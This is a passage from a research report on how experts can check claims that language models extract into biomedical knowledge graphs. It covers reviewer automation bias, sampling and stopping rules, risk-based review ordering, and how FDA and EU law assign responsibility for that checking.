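| 0.25 | 8 | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 12 | 1.2% |
| 1 (identical) | 20 | 2.0% |

If the two reviewers' misses have a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer removes 8 of the 20 errors, half as many as if the misses were independent. A second reviewer also adds false rejections. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 5 percent of the 900 correct claims, one would remove 45, and two working independently would remove about 88. Teams therefore usually send disputed claims to a third person instead of deleting them.

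### Which remedies work

*Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, by Tang, Wang and colleagues, reports a randomized trial of how much a second person reduces errors. The 100 participants extracted data on harms from reports of drug trials or of trials of other treatments, then cross-checked their work. Cross-checking reduced the error rate per study by only about a third, from 64.7 to 44.9 percent for drug trials and from 59.9 to 39.5 percent for the others. Tang and colleagues suggest considering a third extractor.

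The second reviewer should not see the first one's verdict. *Investigating physician trust in AI systems* describes an experiment in which radiologists and other physicians read chest X-rays with advice labeled as coming from either an AI system or a radiologist. Wrong advice misled them under both labels. A colleague's mistaken approval may mislead a curator just as easily.

The evidence for showing checkers the source passage is good but indirect. *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* reports that researchers found the AI's output useful mainly for locating information in the paper, and easier verification should reduce deference to the AI. The passage has to be long enough, because a highlighted sentence from an abstract can match the triple perfectly while the missing dose or subgroup is three pages later.

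An explanation written by the model is no substitute for the source passage. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 257 medical students choose drugs for 15 patients, with advice from GPT-4o that was right 73 percent of the time. Adding an explanation raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong. For capable students who were suitably unsure of their answers, the drop was 12.4 points. Explanations of wrong advice lowered accuracy by 6.6 points when students were also shown the model's probabilities, compared with 3.1 points when they weren't.

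A popular remedy is to hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has judged the case. Khanna's students and the pathology experts recorded their own judgments first, but wrong advice still misled some of them. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders with 70 US physicians and a customized GPT-4. Physicians scored 85 percent when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82 percent when they gave their own first, a difference that could be due to chance. They scored 75 percent with conventional resources alone. On final diagnoses and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who gave their own first.

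These results don't rule out having experts judge first as a safeguard for extracted claims. The AI in that trial was usually right and scored higher than the physicians, so following it tended to help, and the researchers planted no errors. Judging before seeing the AI's advice might matter more when the advice is wrong. The physicians' diagnoses also influenced the AI. In a sample of cases, all three of the physician's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent list 48 percent of the time when the AI had seen them, and 3 percent of the time when it hadn't. An AI model that serves as a second reader shouldn't see the expert's verdict either.

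Judging first also leaves a record of what the reviewer thought before seeing the machine's answer. For the clopidogrel sentence, a curator could read the passage, write down the relation and its conditions, and only then see the triple. If the two differ, a third person could decide between them without knowing which answer came from the machine. However, the curator has to repeat the extraction, which loses most of the time saved.

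Software can also withhold the AI's answer only when the model's confidence is low. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians and found that this approach also increased false negatives (missed cases).

A team could measure a reviewer's vigilance directly by mixing 50 altered claims into their normal work and removing them afterwards. Airport security services already do something similar by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage. If the reviewer caught 40 of the 50, the estimated catch rate would be 80 percent, with a confidence interval of about 67 to 89 percent. If 10 percent of the extracted claims were wrong, between 1.1 and 3.3 percent of all claims would be wrong and still pass. As in tests of AI judges, the planted errors need to resemble the extractor's real ones. A reviewer who catches (diabetes,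 has_finding_site, urban area) every time may still approve (clopidogrel, causes, stent thrombosis).

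## How many claims must be checked, and which ones first?

A large knowledge graph holds far more claims than experts have time to read. MedKGent, for example, contains 2,971,384 triples. Two minutes per triple is enough only for a quick comparison with the abstract, yet at that rate checking each one once would take about 99,000 hours, or 62 working years.

### Short lists

Experts can check everything when the list is short. *The effect of ICU-tailored drug-drug interaction alerts on medication prescribing and monitoring*, a trial protocol, describes one way to shorten it. The researchers planned to choose interactions from a drug database by how often they occur in intensive care and how severe they are, then have a panel of intensive care doctors and hospital pharmacists judge each one. An interaction would count as relevant if it called for extra monitoring or if doctors should always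 avoid the combination. The prescribing software would stop showing alerts for the rest.

*Clinically Relevant Interactions with Anti-Infectives on Intensive Care Units* describes a similar process in Germany. The researchers started with a national database in which hospital pharmacists record medication errors and their own interventions. They kept drug pairs that included an anti-infective and appeared at least twice, and a seven-member panel rated them.

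If three experts each spent ten minutes on every interaction in a hospital's list of 400, the work would take 200 hours of expert time. A single recommendation may depend on even fewer claims. The clopidogrel alert depends on perhaps a dozen, such as which variants reduce CYP2C19 function, how carriers do on each drug, and who should not take prasugrel. If interactions are chosen by frequency, the panel may never review a rare but lethal one.

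### What a random sample shows

For a larger collection, a team can check a random sample and estimate the error rate of the whole. If a share p of the claims is wrong, the probability that n randomly chosen claims are all correct is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper limit, at 95 percent confidence, on the error rate after a sample with no errors:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

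For samples of more than about 30 claims, 3/n is a good approximation. The size of the graph hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample.

| Claims checked, no errors found | Upper limit on the error rate | Wrong triples this would allow in MedKGent's graph | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | about 173,000 | under 2 hours |
| 299 | 1% | about 29,700 | 10 hours |
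| 2,995 | 0.1% | about 2,970 | 100 hours |

Few graphs would pass. At the error rates the two AI judges found before merging, 50 MedKGent triples would contain six or seven invalid ones on average.

*On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) describes acceptance sampling, in which a team decides in advance how many items in a batch to check and how many errors to allow, then accepts or rejects the batch. For a 1 percent error limit, the team could check 299 claims and allow no errors, or check 473 and allow one. The larger sample is less likely to reject a good batch. If 1 claim in 1,000 is wrong, the first plan rejects the batch 26 percent of the time and the second 8 percent. The team can't draw a new sample after a failure and report only the clean one, because a bad batch would eventually pass.

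The sample also has to be random. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026), which applies this kind of sampling to the links between names in biomedical text and standard concepts, stresses that the estimate must be unbiased. Checking only claims that curators happened to look up or that users complained about would bias the estimate. The table assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice 80 percent, a 1 percent limit requires 373 claims without a detected error instead of 299.

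### Rare relations and unread claims

A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate in a rare type of relation. Suppose a graph of 100,000 claims includes 500 drug interactions, of which 200 are wrong, and every other claim is correct. The overall error rate is 0.2 percent. A random sample of 299 claims would contain one or two interactions on average and would have a 55 percent chance of containing no errors. The team could correctly report an error rate below 1 percent while 40 percent of its interaction claims were wrong.

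*KGEval* (2016), an early paper on the accuracy of automatically built knowledge graphs, recommends measuring accuracy for each relation as well as overall. Zhang and colleagues reported results by relation for MedKGent. AI models judged about 90 percent of the triples valid for most relations, and somewhat fewer for "Negative correlate." But "Drug interact" is among the rarest relations in the graph, so the two human annotators probably saw few examples of it.

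The remedy is to sample each relation separately. At two minutes per claim, checking 299 claims for each of MedKGent's 12 relations would take about 120 hours, for a total of 3,588 claims. When a relation has few claims and errors in them could be dangerous, it is better to check them all. Checking all 500 interactions in the example would take about 17 hours.

Sampling each relation separately still verifies only the claims that someone reads. If an audit estimated the error rate of MedKGent's graph at below 1 percent, thousands of triples could still be wrong, and nobody would know which ones. A prescriber who saw an alert based on an unread triple would have some evidence about the system that extracted the triple, but no one would have compared that triple with its source.

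### An audit of 50 links

*Text-Attributed Knowledge Graph Enrichment with Large Language Models for Medical Concept Representation* (Nayebi Kerdabadi, Hadizadeh Moghaddam and colleagues, 2026) describes a graph of diagnoses, drugs and procedures built to help software predict a patient's next diagnoses. The system finds pairs of codes for these items that are statistically associated in hospital records, and a language model gives each pair one of 28 labels, such as "treats". The links have no source sentence, so a reviewer can judge whether they are true but not whether they accurately reflect a text.

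The researchers took five links from each of the ten most common relations. Two clinicians independently rated every link from 1 (wrong) to 5 (correct), using general clinical knowledge. The average rating was 4.84. "Treats" and "risk factor for" both averaged 5.00, and "no significant relation" had the lowest average, 4.40. The spread of the ratings within each relation implies that no link averaged below 4.

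This is reasonable evidence that common kinds of links usually make sense to clinicians. The sample included two relations that matter for safety, "causes adverse event" (4.70) and "interacts with" (4.90). But five good links for a relation are compatible with an error rate as high as 45 percent.

The 5.8 percent limit for 50 correct claims doesn't apply to the whole graph either. The sample weighted the ten relations equally, regardless of how common each was, and left out the other 18. Those 18 include all three relations for contraindications, where a wrong link could lead a doctor to withhold a drug that a patient needs. Checking 59 randomly chosen contraindications would have taken about two hours and, if none were wrong, would have put an upper limit of 5 percent on their error rate.

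The clinicians also weren't judging links for particular patients, so their ratings don't show whether a link would apply to any one patient's care. Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues acknowledge that the audit was small and call it an initial validation. That may be enough for a graph that supports prediction research, but a hospital would need much more validation before using the same graph to generate alerts.

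### Ordering claims by expected harm

When experts can't read everything, they should start with the claims that could do the most harm. A simple estimate multiplies three numbers:

expected harm = chance of error × consequence × reach

Consequence is how much a wrong claim would harm a patient or user, and reach is how many people it would affect. This table compares three invented claims, with consequence scored from 1 (wasted time) to 100 (possible death).

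| Claim | Confidence score | Chance of error | Consequence | People reached per year | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How often to take methotrexate for rheumatoid arthritis | 0.98 | 0.02 | 100 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Which stent patients should avoid clopidogrel | 0.90 | 0.10 | 50 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| A gene's association with a rare trait, shown in a research tool | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1 | 50 | 20 |

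Ranking claims by expected harm puts the dosing claim ahead of the gene association, even though the dosing claim is 20 times less likely to be wrong, because taking methotrexate daily instead of weekly can kill. The dosing claim would stay ahead unless its chance of error fell below 1 in 25,000. A team that checked the lowest-confidence claims first would start with the gene association instead.

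The consequence scores are judgments, so clinicians and pharmacists should set them. They can be rough, because the gene association would still rank last if any one number were off by a factor of ten. Estimates of the chance of error should come from audits of similar claims where possible, because raw confidence scores are often poorly calibrated.

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) proposes ranking AI answers for review by their risk of error, the severity of the error, the effort needed to review them, and how readily a reviewer can fix the problem. Including effort is sensible. If the methotrexate claim takes 30 minutes to check and the clopidogrel claim takes three hours, checking the methotrexate claim prevents about 12 times as much expected harm per minute.

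Ranking claims partly by how easy their errors are to fix is riskier in medicine. The paper treats a distorted scope as harder to fix than a wrong value, because the reviewer may have to reconstruct the claim. The clopidogrel claim has a distorted scope because it lost its subgroup, so this factor would move it down the queue. But a reviewer can withdraw a dangerous claim without repairing it, so a difficult repair shouldn't delay the review.

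### Errors that many claims share

If software maps "influenza" to the vaccine instead of the disease, every claim that uses the mapping will contain the error. It therefore seems efficient to review such mappings first, in order of the probability that each is wrong multiplied by the number of claims that use it.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?*, tested this rule on graphs that Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-4.1 had extracted from general, not biomedical, documents. Their simulated reviewers repaired everything they checked, with a budget of 20 percent of the cost of reviewing every fact. On documents reserved for final testing, the rule left 4.0 to 4.7 percentage points more of the original errors in place than a plan that also considered the other mistakes in each fact. It also did worse than ignoring the shared mappings and reviewing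 facts one by one.

The rule fails because a fact can contain two errors. In one of the paper's examples, the first fact has a 60 percent chance that its entity and relation are both wrong, and the second has a 40 percent chance that only its entity is wrong. Under the rule, the reviewer checks the first fact's entity, but correcting it alone never makes the fact right because the relation is also wrong. Correcting the second fact's entity repairs that fact 40 percent of the time. In the graphs that linked entities across documents, 28 to 29 percent of the wrong facts had errors in more than one part.

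The reach of a shared mapping should be the number of biomedical claims that correcting it would make right. A simple way to estimate this is to multiply the chance that the mapping is wrong by the chance that the rest of the claim is correct. Lin and colleagues found that a plan of this kind did about as well as a more complicated one.

They also had a second model check each fact against its document, to test whether better confidence scores improve an audit. The check improved the ranking of errors, raising AUROC from 0.883 to 0.895 for Qwen3.5-27B's facts and from 0.879 to 0.930 for GPT-4.1's. It brought no clear benefit with a 10 percent budget, because about 98.5 percent of the facts in the review queue were wrong even without it. With a 30 percent budget, the audits removed 33 and 71 more errors, respectively, on top of about 2,450 each.

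But those graphs were unusually inaccurate. Between 58 and 69 percent of the facts the researchers could verify were wrong, so it was easy to fill a short queue with errors. When the researchers removed wrong facts until 80 percent of the rest were correct, the second check found 22 and 56 more errors at the 10 percent budget. Better scores would probably help more in a graph like MedKGent's, where errors are less common.

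The better plans still outperformed the others when Lin and colleagues assumed that up to 30 percent of repairs would fail. But the simulation involved no human participants and didn't include reviewers who introduce new mistakes. Changing the order in which claims are checked also can't recover claims that the models never extracted. Five extraction set-ups together found only 35 percent of the facts that annotators had marked in the development documents.

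### Updating the order during review

Reviewers' decisions can show which of the remaining claims need attention. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, tested this on the records of 136 patients with multiple myeloma. GPT-5-mini decided whether each change of treatment began a new "line" of therapy, a distinction researchers use to compare patients at the same stage. Clinicians had already made these decisions themselves for an earlier study.

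The model was wrong in 56 of 780 decisions (7 percent), but its error rate varied widely by situation, and most errors occurred in a few unusual ones. Switches to a different class of drug made up 63 percent of the decisions but accounted for only 3 of the errors. When patients resumed a certain two-drug combination, the model was wrong in 8 of 17 cases.

The method groups similar decisions and estimates the chance of error in each group:

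chance of error = (e + 4π) / (n + 4)

Here n is the number of decisions in the group that clinicians have reviewed, e is the number they overturned, and π is a starting estimate based on how consistently clinicians decide such cases. With π = 0.30, the estimate is 0.30 before any reviews. If clinicians then review 16 decisions and overturn one, and π stays the same, the estimate falls to 2.2/20 = 0.11. The overall confidence for a patient is the product of the confidence in each decision, so five decisions at 0.95 give 0.77. Clinicians review the patients with the lowest overall confidence, and the model receives their decisions as examples for the next round.

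Oni and colleagues compared what share of a patient group clinicians would have to review to leave no more than 5 percent of all the patients with an uncorrected error.

| Method of choosing patients | Share reviewed |
|---|---|
| Random | 81.9% |
| Lowest confidence stated by the model | 62.2% |
| Lowest confidence based on clinicians' decisions | 44.6% |
| Perfect knowledge of which patients had errors | 29.8% |

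The model's stated confidence was a weak guide because 96 percent of its ratings were 8 or higher out of 10. The 5 percent error target applies to all patients, including those whom clinicians had already reviewed. With 44.6 percent reviewed, about 9 percent of the unreviewed patients still had an error.

In practice, a team wouldn't know the true rate of remaining errors. The method estimates it by adding up the chance of error for every unreviewed patient and dividing by the size of the whole group. The estimate reached 5 percent when clinicians had reviewed a median of 56 percent of the patients. The actual rate was then 2.1 percent, and it didn't exceed 5 percent in any of the 100 simulated groups. Stopping at that point would have been safe, but clinicians would have reviewed more patients than necessary.

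The simulated groups all came from the same 136 patients, and the study treated the clinicians' decisions as correct. The method should still suit extracted claims, because their errors also cluster. A team could group claims by relation, type of source and type of name, then first check the groups where experts overturn the most claims. It would also need to consider how serious an error would be and how far it would spread, because the method gives every patient with an error equal weight.

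### Reading likely correct claims first

Someone auditing an existing graph wants to find errors quickly, while a curator adding new entries to a database wants a queue with as many usable entries as possible. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Agreement*, built such a queue for names of genes, diseases, chemicals and other entities. Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, proposed names from biomedical texts. A scorer trained on labeled examples then ranked the names, using which models agreed on each one and features such as its length.

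With a target of 95 percent correct, the scorer selected 1,340 names from the test documents, of which 1,258 were correct. All eight models agreed on only 293 names, of which 279 were correct. Across the four main datasets, 6.0 percent of the names that all eight models proposed were wrong by the datasets' rules.

When Cao and colleagues tested the scorer on datasets it hadn't been trained on, an average of 91.0 percent of the selected names were correct instead of 95 percent. They therefore recommend using the scores to set the order of review rather than to accept names automatically.

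### Training a filter on expert labels

Experts can also label a small sample of claims to train software that checks the rest. *DrugReX* (Huang, Paek and colleagues, 2025) did this with claims extracted by SemRep, to look for existing drugs that might treat Alzheimer's disease and related dementias. Two experts judged at least 100 claims for each type of relation, and a third settled their disagreements. Combined with labels from an earlier study, this gave 8,241 examples. The researchers trained six language models on them and used the best, PubMedBERT, to remove false claims.

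SemRep had produced more than 100 million relationships. Applying the filter and removing very general terms left 25 million. The filter relied on expert labels for fewer than 1 in 10,000 of the original relationships.

Filtered claims still need to be checked, however. PubMedBERT had an F1 score of 0.808 on the labeled examples. If its precision was about the same and held for the full collection, nearly one in five of the remaining claims, almost 5 million, would be wrong. Huang and colleagues also left out negated relations, such as a finding that a drug does not inhibit a protein, to reduce conflicts in the graph.

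That may be acceptable in a search for drug candidates, because laboratory work and trials come before any new treatment. Prescribing software has no such later test. A filter could shorten the list experts read, but someone would still have to check the claims that trigger alerts.

### When to stop

A stopping rule should state how much error the team will tolerate, what evidence would show that the claims meet that limit, and what would trigger a new check. The team should write the rule before the review begins. Otherwise, it may be tempted to stop when time runs out and call the result acceptable.

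The tolerated error should depend on the possible harm. Suppose that a hospital has 20,000 extracted claims. Of these, 600 state a dose or a contraindication or can trigger an alert, and the other 19,400 appear only in a research search tool. Its rule might look like this:

| Part of the rule | Claims that affect prescribing (600) | Claims in the research tool (19,400) |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated error | No known errors; at most 0.5% estimated to remain | At most 1% in each relation |
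| Evidence | Two experts check every claim, with planted errors to measure what they miss | No more than one error in 473 random claims from each relation |
| If the claims fail | Withdraw them until experts correct them | Read the whole relation or remove it |
| Routine recheck | Every year | Every two years |

Even the fully checked claims will contain some errors. If 30 of the 600 (5 percent) were wrong before checking and the two experts together missed one error in ten, three wrong claims would remain, which is exactly the 0.5 percent limit.

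For the research tool, the team could first read the claims with the highest expected harm, then draw its random sample from the rest. It shouldn't use the error rate in the first group to describe the remaining claims, because it chose that group for its risk. A running estimate like the one in the myeloma study could help the team decide when to draw the sample.

Some events should trigger a new check before the scheduled date. If the extraction model or prompt changes, experts should check a new sample, because the old one came from a different system. After a retraction or a major new trial, they can recheck only the claims that depend on that evidence. If a wrong claim reaches a clinician, the team should withdraw it and look for the same mistake in claims with the same relation, source or name mapping.

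## Whom does the law make responsible for the check?

Neither US nor EU law clearly requires anyone to compare each extracted claim with its source. In the United States, a developer's duties depend first on whether the software counts as a medical device. If it does, the developer has to follow FDA's rules for device manufacturers. If it doesn't, patients depend largely on clinicians to judge the software's recommendations independently.

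### The four US criteria

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress removed some clinical decision support from the legal definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption. This guidance isn't legally binding, and the current version dates from January 29, 2026. A software function is exempt only if it meets all four criteria:

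1. It doesn't analyze medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart trace or a DNA sequence.
2. It displays or analyzes medical information, either about a patient or from sources such as clinical studies and guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or recommends options, without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. It allows the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

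Under the first criterion, FDA treats as a device any software that reads a file of variants from a sequencing machine and recommends treatments. But software can be exempt if a clinician enters the result of an authorized genetic test for lung cancer and the software lists the drugs approved for use with that test. By analogy, an alert about clopidogrel is more likely to be exempt if it uses a CYP2C19 result already in the patient's record than if it reads the sequencing file.

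Software that gives recommendations to patients or their caregivers fails the third criterion, so a public chatbot can't use this exemption. A function that gives a single directive, such as "prescribe prasugrel", also fails. However, FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the function meets the other criteria.

### What counts as verified information

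Under the second criterion, FDA accepts peer-reviewed studies, clinical guidelines, textbooks and approved drug labels as medical information. Other information must be "independently verified and validated" as accurate, reliable and supported by evidence, and it can't omit anything material.

FDA doesn't mention extracted claims in its account of this criterion, so we can only infer how it applies to them. The better reading seems to be that the developer must verify the claim as well as choose a good source. A peer-reviewed source is a weak argument that a claim qualifies if the extractor changed its meaning. A journal's reviewers would have approved the original sentence about clopidogrel, but they never saw the triple, which omits a subgroup and comparator that are probably material.

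Even on that reading, FDA doesn't specify who counts as independent, or whether a person has to read every claim. A developer would have a strong case if its curators had checked every claim that can trigger an alert, and a weak one if it had relied on the extractor's own confidence scores, which aren't independent of the extractor. Checking a random sample is harder to classify, because it leaves most claims unread.

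One FDA example that comes close to this problem is software that summarizes a radiologist's findings and recommends a diagnosis based on guidelines. FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for this software, but it would regulate a version whose information can't be traced to "well-understood and accepted sources". In *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, a set of slides for an FDA webinar, Faruq and Deoras (2026) confirm that such a version fails the second criterion.

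The example concerns where information comes from, not whether software has read it correctly. Still, it suggests that the graph Nayebi Kerdabadi and colleagues built from hospital records, which has no source sentences, would probably be harder to defend than one that stores the exact passage behind each claim.

FDA also lists drug interaction notifications as an example of exempt software, provided they meet the fourth criterion. The software can use current drug labels or other up-to-date, peer-reviewed sources. FDA wants developers to display the source prominently and keep the information current. For interaction alerts, it suggests a direct link to a trusted source such as DailyMed, the US government's collection of drug labels. An interaction extracted from a 1985 abstract would have a peer-reviewed source, but without a later check the developer couldn't show that it was up to date.

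### Whether the clinician can review the basis

To meet the fourth criterion, FDA recommends that developers describe the intended users and patients, the information the software needs, how the algorithm works, and how well it did in clinical studies. The software should also point out missing patient information. A clopidogrel alert would therefore need to flag a missing CYP2C19 result for the prescriber.

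Two examples show how much detail FDA expects. Software that ranks cancer drugs using a database of clinical studies meets the criterion because it identifies the full study reports, summarizes the strength of each study, and shows which studies best match the patient. FDA treats similar software for depression as a device because it doesn't provide the full reports or identify the best-matching studies.

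By analogy, an alert that displayed only "clopidogrel causes stent thrombosis, confidence 0.99" would fail, because a cardiologist couldn't tell from the score which patients were in the study or which drugs it compared. An alert with the supporting sentence and a link to the full paper would come much closer to passing. A PubMed number alone might not be enough, because many papers are behind a paywall. The developer would probably also have to explain that a language model extracted the claims and report how often it made mistakes.

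The fourth criterion is limited as a safeguard because it concerns what the software is intended to let a clinician do and doesn't require any clinician to do it. A prescriber could see 40 alerts in a day, each with a link to its source, and never open one of the links. FDA asks developers to put the most important information first and notes that some may need to run usability tests. A useful test would show clinicians the clopidogrel alert and measure how many notice that the study included only carriers.

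Even a diligent prescriber rarely has time to weigh the other trials, so the exemption works best if curators and specialists have already checked the source and the evidence.

### Why time-critical tools fail

The FDA doesn't exempt software intended for urgent decisions, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for a recommendation. It also argues that automation bias gets worse under time pressure, citing a 2004 engineering paper. The pathology experiment described earlier only partly supports this, since time pressure seemed to make errors larger but not more common.

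In FDA's examples, whether software is regulated can depend on how soon the predicted event would occur. FDA doesn't intend to regulate software that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the same software predicted an event in the next 24 hours, FDA would regulate it as a device. An alarm for sepsis or stroke is also a device.

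FDA discussed time-critical decisions under the third criterion in its 2022 guidance and has now moved them to the fourth. The law firm Covington concludes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the agency's overall approach hasn't changed, and points out that FDA still doesn't define "time critical".

That uncertainty could affect the clopidogrel alert. At a routine follow-up visit, a cardiologist has time to open the trial report. During an emergency procedure to place a stent, the same alert might well be time-critical, and the software would then be a device even if experts had checked every claim in it. This makes practical sense because the prescriber can't check the source in an emergency, so the manufacturer has to make sure the claim is right beforehand.

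Even if software counts as a device, an expert may not have read each of its claims. The FDA generally looks at evidence about the whole product, and how much it requires depends on the risk. A manufacturer could submit good overall results for software that still contains some wrong claims.

### FDA's discussion paper on generative AI

On August 18, 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper seeking comments on how to regulate these products. FDA states that the paper isn't draft guidance and proposes no change in policy. The agency also leaves open whether it would need new legal powers. In *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), Covington lawyers note that FDA hasn't settled which generative AI functions are devices, and that formal policy could be months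 or years away.

FDA's proposed grid rates a software function by how independently it acts, from giving neutral information to taking action without supervision, and by how serious the consequences would be if someone relied on a wrong output. Suggesting hydrocortisone for poison ivy ranks low, while advising a person with chest pain whether to go to an emergency department ranks high, even though the software only gives information. According to FDA, adding "talk to your doctor" doesn't make such advice less directive.

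On this grid, a gene's association with a rare trait in a research tool would rank low, and an alert to avoid clopidogrel would rank much higher. The grid resembles the earlier expected-harm calculation for choosing which claims to check first, but it leaves out the chance of error and the number of patients affected. A developer would still need both to decide how to divide experts' time.

FDA is considering an approach to testing before release that is based loosely on how clinicians qualify to practice. The manufacturer would first run the finished product, not just the underlying language model, through a set of benchmarks. These could cover drug interactions, contraindications, doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, and whether the product's answers overstate certainty about contested or outdated information.

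The manufacturer would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, for example by running the product on past cases, running it in a hospital without showing its output to the people giving care, or having clinicians judge its output on real cases. Some products might need a prospective clinical study, but Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), another law firm's summary, says FDA doesn't expect one in every case.

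Clinicians who judge the output would have to be independent of both the manufacturer and the developer of the underlying model. If a question has no single correct answer, they could compare the product with the consensus of a qualified panel or with a typical clinician. FDA says its expectations about independence "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". So the agency is at least open to AI judges, although an AI judge from an unrelated company can still make the same mistakes as the product.

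After release, independent clinicians could review a sample of the product's real outputs, and the manufacturer could repeat the benchmarks to see whether performance has changed. FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before release in return for stronger monitoring afterwards.

Sampling outputs is a good way to find common failures in extracted claims, but it can miss rare, dangerous ones. If a wrong claim about a rare but lethal drug interaction appears in 1 in 10,000 outputs, a random sample of 299 would have only about a 3 percent chance of including it. Experts should therefore check the most dangerous claims before release.

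### The dispute over accountability

FDA also asked how manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and professional societies should share the monitoring. The comment period closed on October 19, 2026. *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that FDA received more than 500 comments and that their advice differed widely.

Several groups that represent doctors and hospitals want developers to be responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that the groups argue the companies that make the tools are best equipped to evaluate them. The AMA, the largest US association of physicians, called for risk-based oversight.

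The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) puts more emphasis on the risk that a badly calibrated framework could delay useful products and discourage investment. The Chamber supports a grid based on independence and consequence, but it wants FDA to leave out software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device. If FDA did so, a prescribing tool that met the four criteria would stay outside the new framework, even if it relied on millions of extracted claims.

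The provider groups' argument is strong when it comes to checking whether a claim is faithful and true, because the developer chooses the extraction model and can inspect the whole database. It is weaker when it comes to checking whether a claim applies to a particular patient, because the developer doesn't know the patient.

Hospitals also make choices that a developer can't control, such as turning off a warning or importing claims into a different system without their labels. It would therefore make sense to hold the developer responsible for the claim, the hospital for how it installs and monitors the software, and the clinician for the decision about the patient. FDA hasn't adopted this division or any other. On November 3, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) described the agency's policy as still to come.

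### EU device rules and human oversight

The EU is more likely than the United States to treat prescribing software as a medical device. In 2017, in a case brought by the French trade association Snitem, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a software function is a medical device if it uses a patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses. In the United States, the FDA lists drug interaction notifications among its examples of exempt software.

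The court applied an older directive, which the EU has since replaced with the Medical Device Regulation. Under Rule 11 of that regulation, software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, so an outside body has to assess it. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. A clopidogrel alert could be in a higher class, because stopping the drug soon after a patient receives a stent can cause a fatal clot.

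Manufacturers also have to evaluate the clinical evidence for their software and monitor it after release. Under EU guidance from 2020, they should show that the software's output has a valid association with the medical condition it concerns. A manufacturer would struggle to show this for a triple that omitted the subgroup the claim applies to. But as in the United States, the assessment covers the product as a whole, and the regulation doesn't explicitly require an expert to read every claim.

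The EU's AI Act adds a requirement for human oversight of high-risk AI systems. A system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs assessment by an outside body. Article 14 requires manufacturers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must let those people understand the system's limits, interpret its output and decide not to follow it, and must help them stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, a hospital that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

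Article 14 doesn't require anyone to verify each output of a medical system. For some systems that identify people from their faces or other biometric data, it does generally require two competent people to confirm an identification separately before anyone acts on it.

Article 10 of the Act sets quality standards for the data that developers use to train, validate and test a high-risk system. It doesn't explicitly mention a database that the system searches while in use. If a chatbot retrieves triples from a knowledge graph, a regulator could argue that errors in the graph make the system inaccurate, since the Act also covers accuracy. That argument is a stronger basis for requiring experts to check the graph than Article 10 alone.

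The Medical Device Regulation already applies to manufacturers of AI medical devices, but the Act's oversight duties don't yet. The Act as adopted in 2024 applies those duties to these products from August 2, 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed allowing a delay until August 2, 2028. A month later, it also proposed moving medical devices to a part of the Act where the high-risk requirements, including Article 14, would not apply to them directly. Since both the date and the duties could change, manufacturers should check the current text of the Act before they plan a release.

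### Disclosure of sources in US record systems

The US government certifies electronic health record systems. Since the start of 2025, a 2024 regulation has required certified systems to disclose information about their decision support. It distinguishes predictive tools, which learn relationships from training data, from other evidence-based tools, such as a fixed rule taken from a guideline.

For evidence-based tools, users must be able to see 13 items of information, including a citation for the research or guideline, the developer, the source of funding and the date of the last revision. For predictive tools, the list has 31 items, including how the developer tested the tool and which uses the developer advises against.

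An alert built from an extracted claim doesn't clearly belong to either group. A language model extracted the claim, but the alert may follow a fixed rule, such as "warn if the patient carries this variant and takes clopidogrel". The fixed rule would make it seem like an evidence-based tool, for which the citation would be the most useful item. A chatbot that writes a recommendation from retrieved triples would probably be predictive. Both classifications are inferences from the regulation's definitions.

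The rule would help a prescriber find the source, but it doesn't require anyone to confirm that the source supports the alert. It also applies mainly to tools supplied by the record system's developer. If a hospital buys a tool from another company, the record system must let the hospital enter the same information, but the rule doesn't require the other company to provide it.

In December 2025, the responsible federal office proposed removing the disclosure requirements for AI, often called "model cards". The proposal has no effect until the office issues a final rule, so developers need to check the current regulation. Even without the requirements, FDA's fourth criterion would still give developers a reason to show their sources, since software that doesn't show them could count as a medical device.

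### Who may be liable

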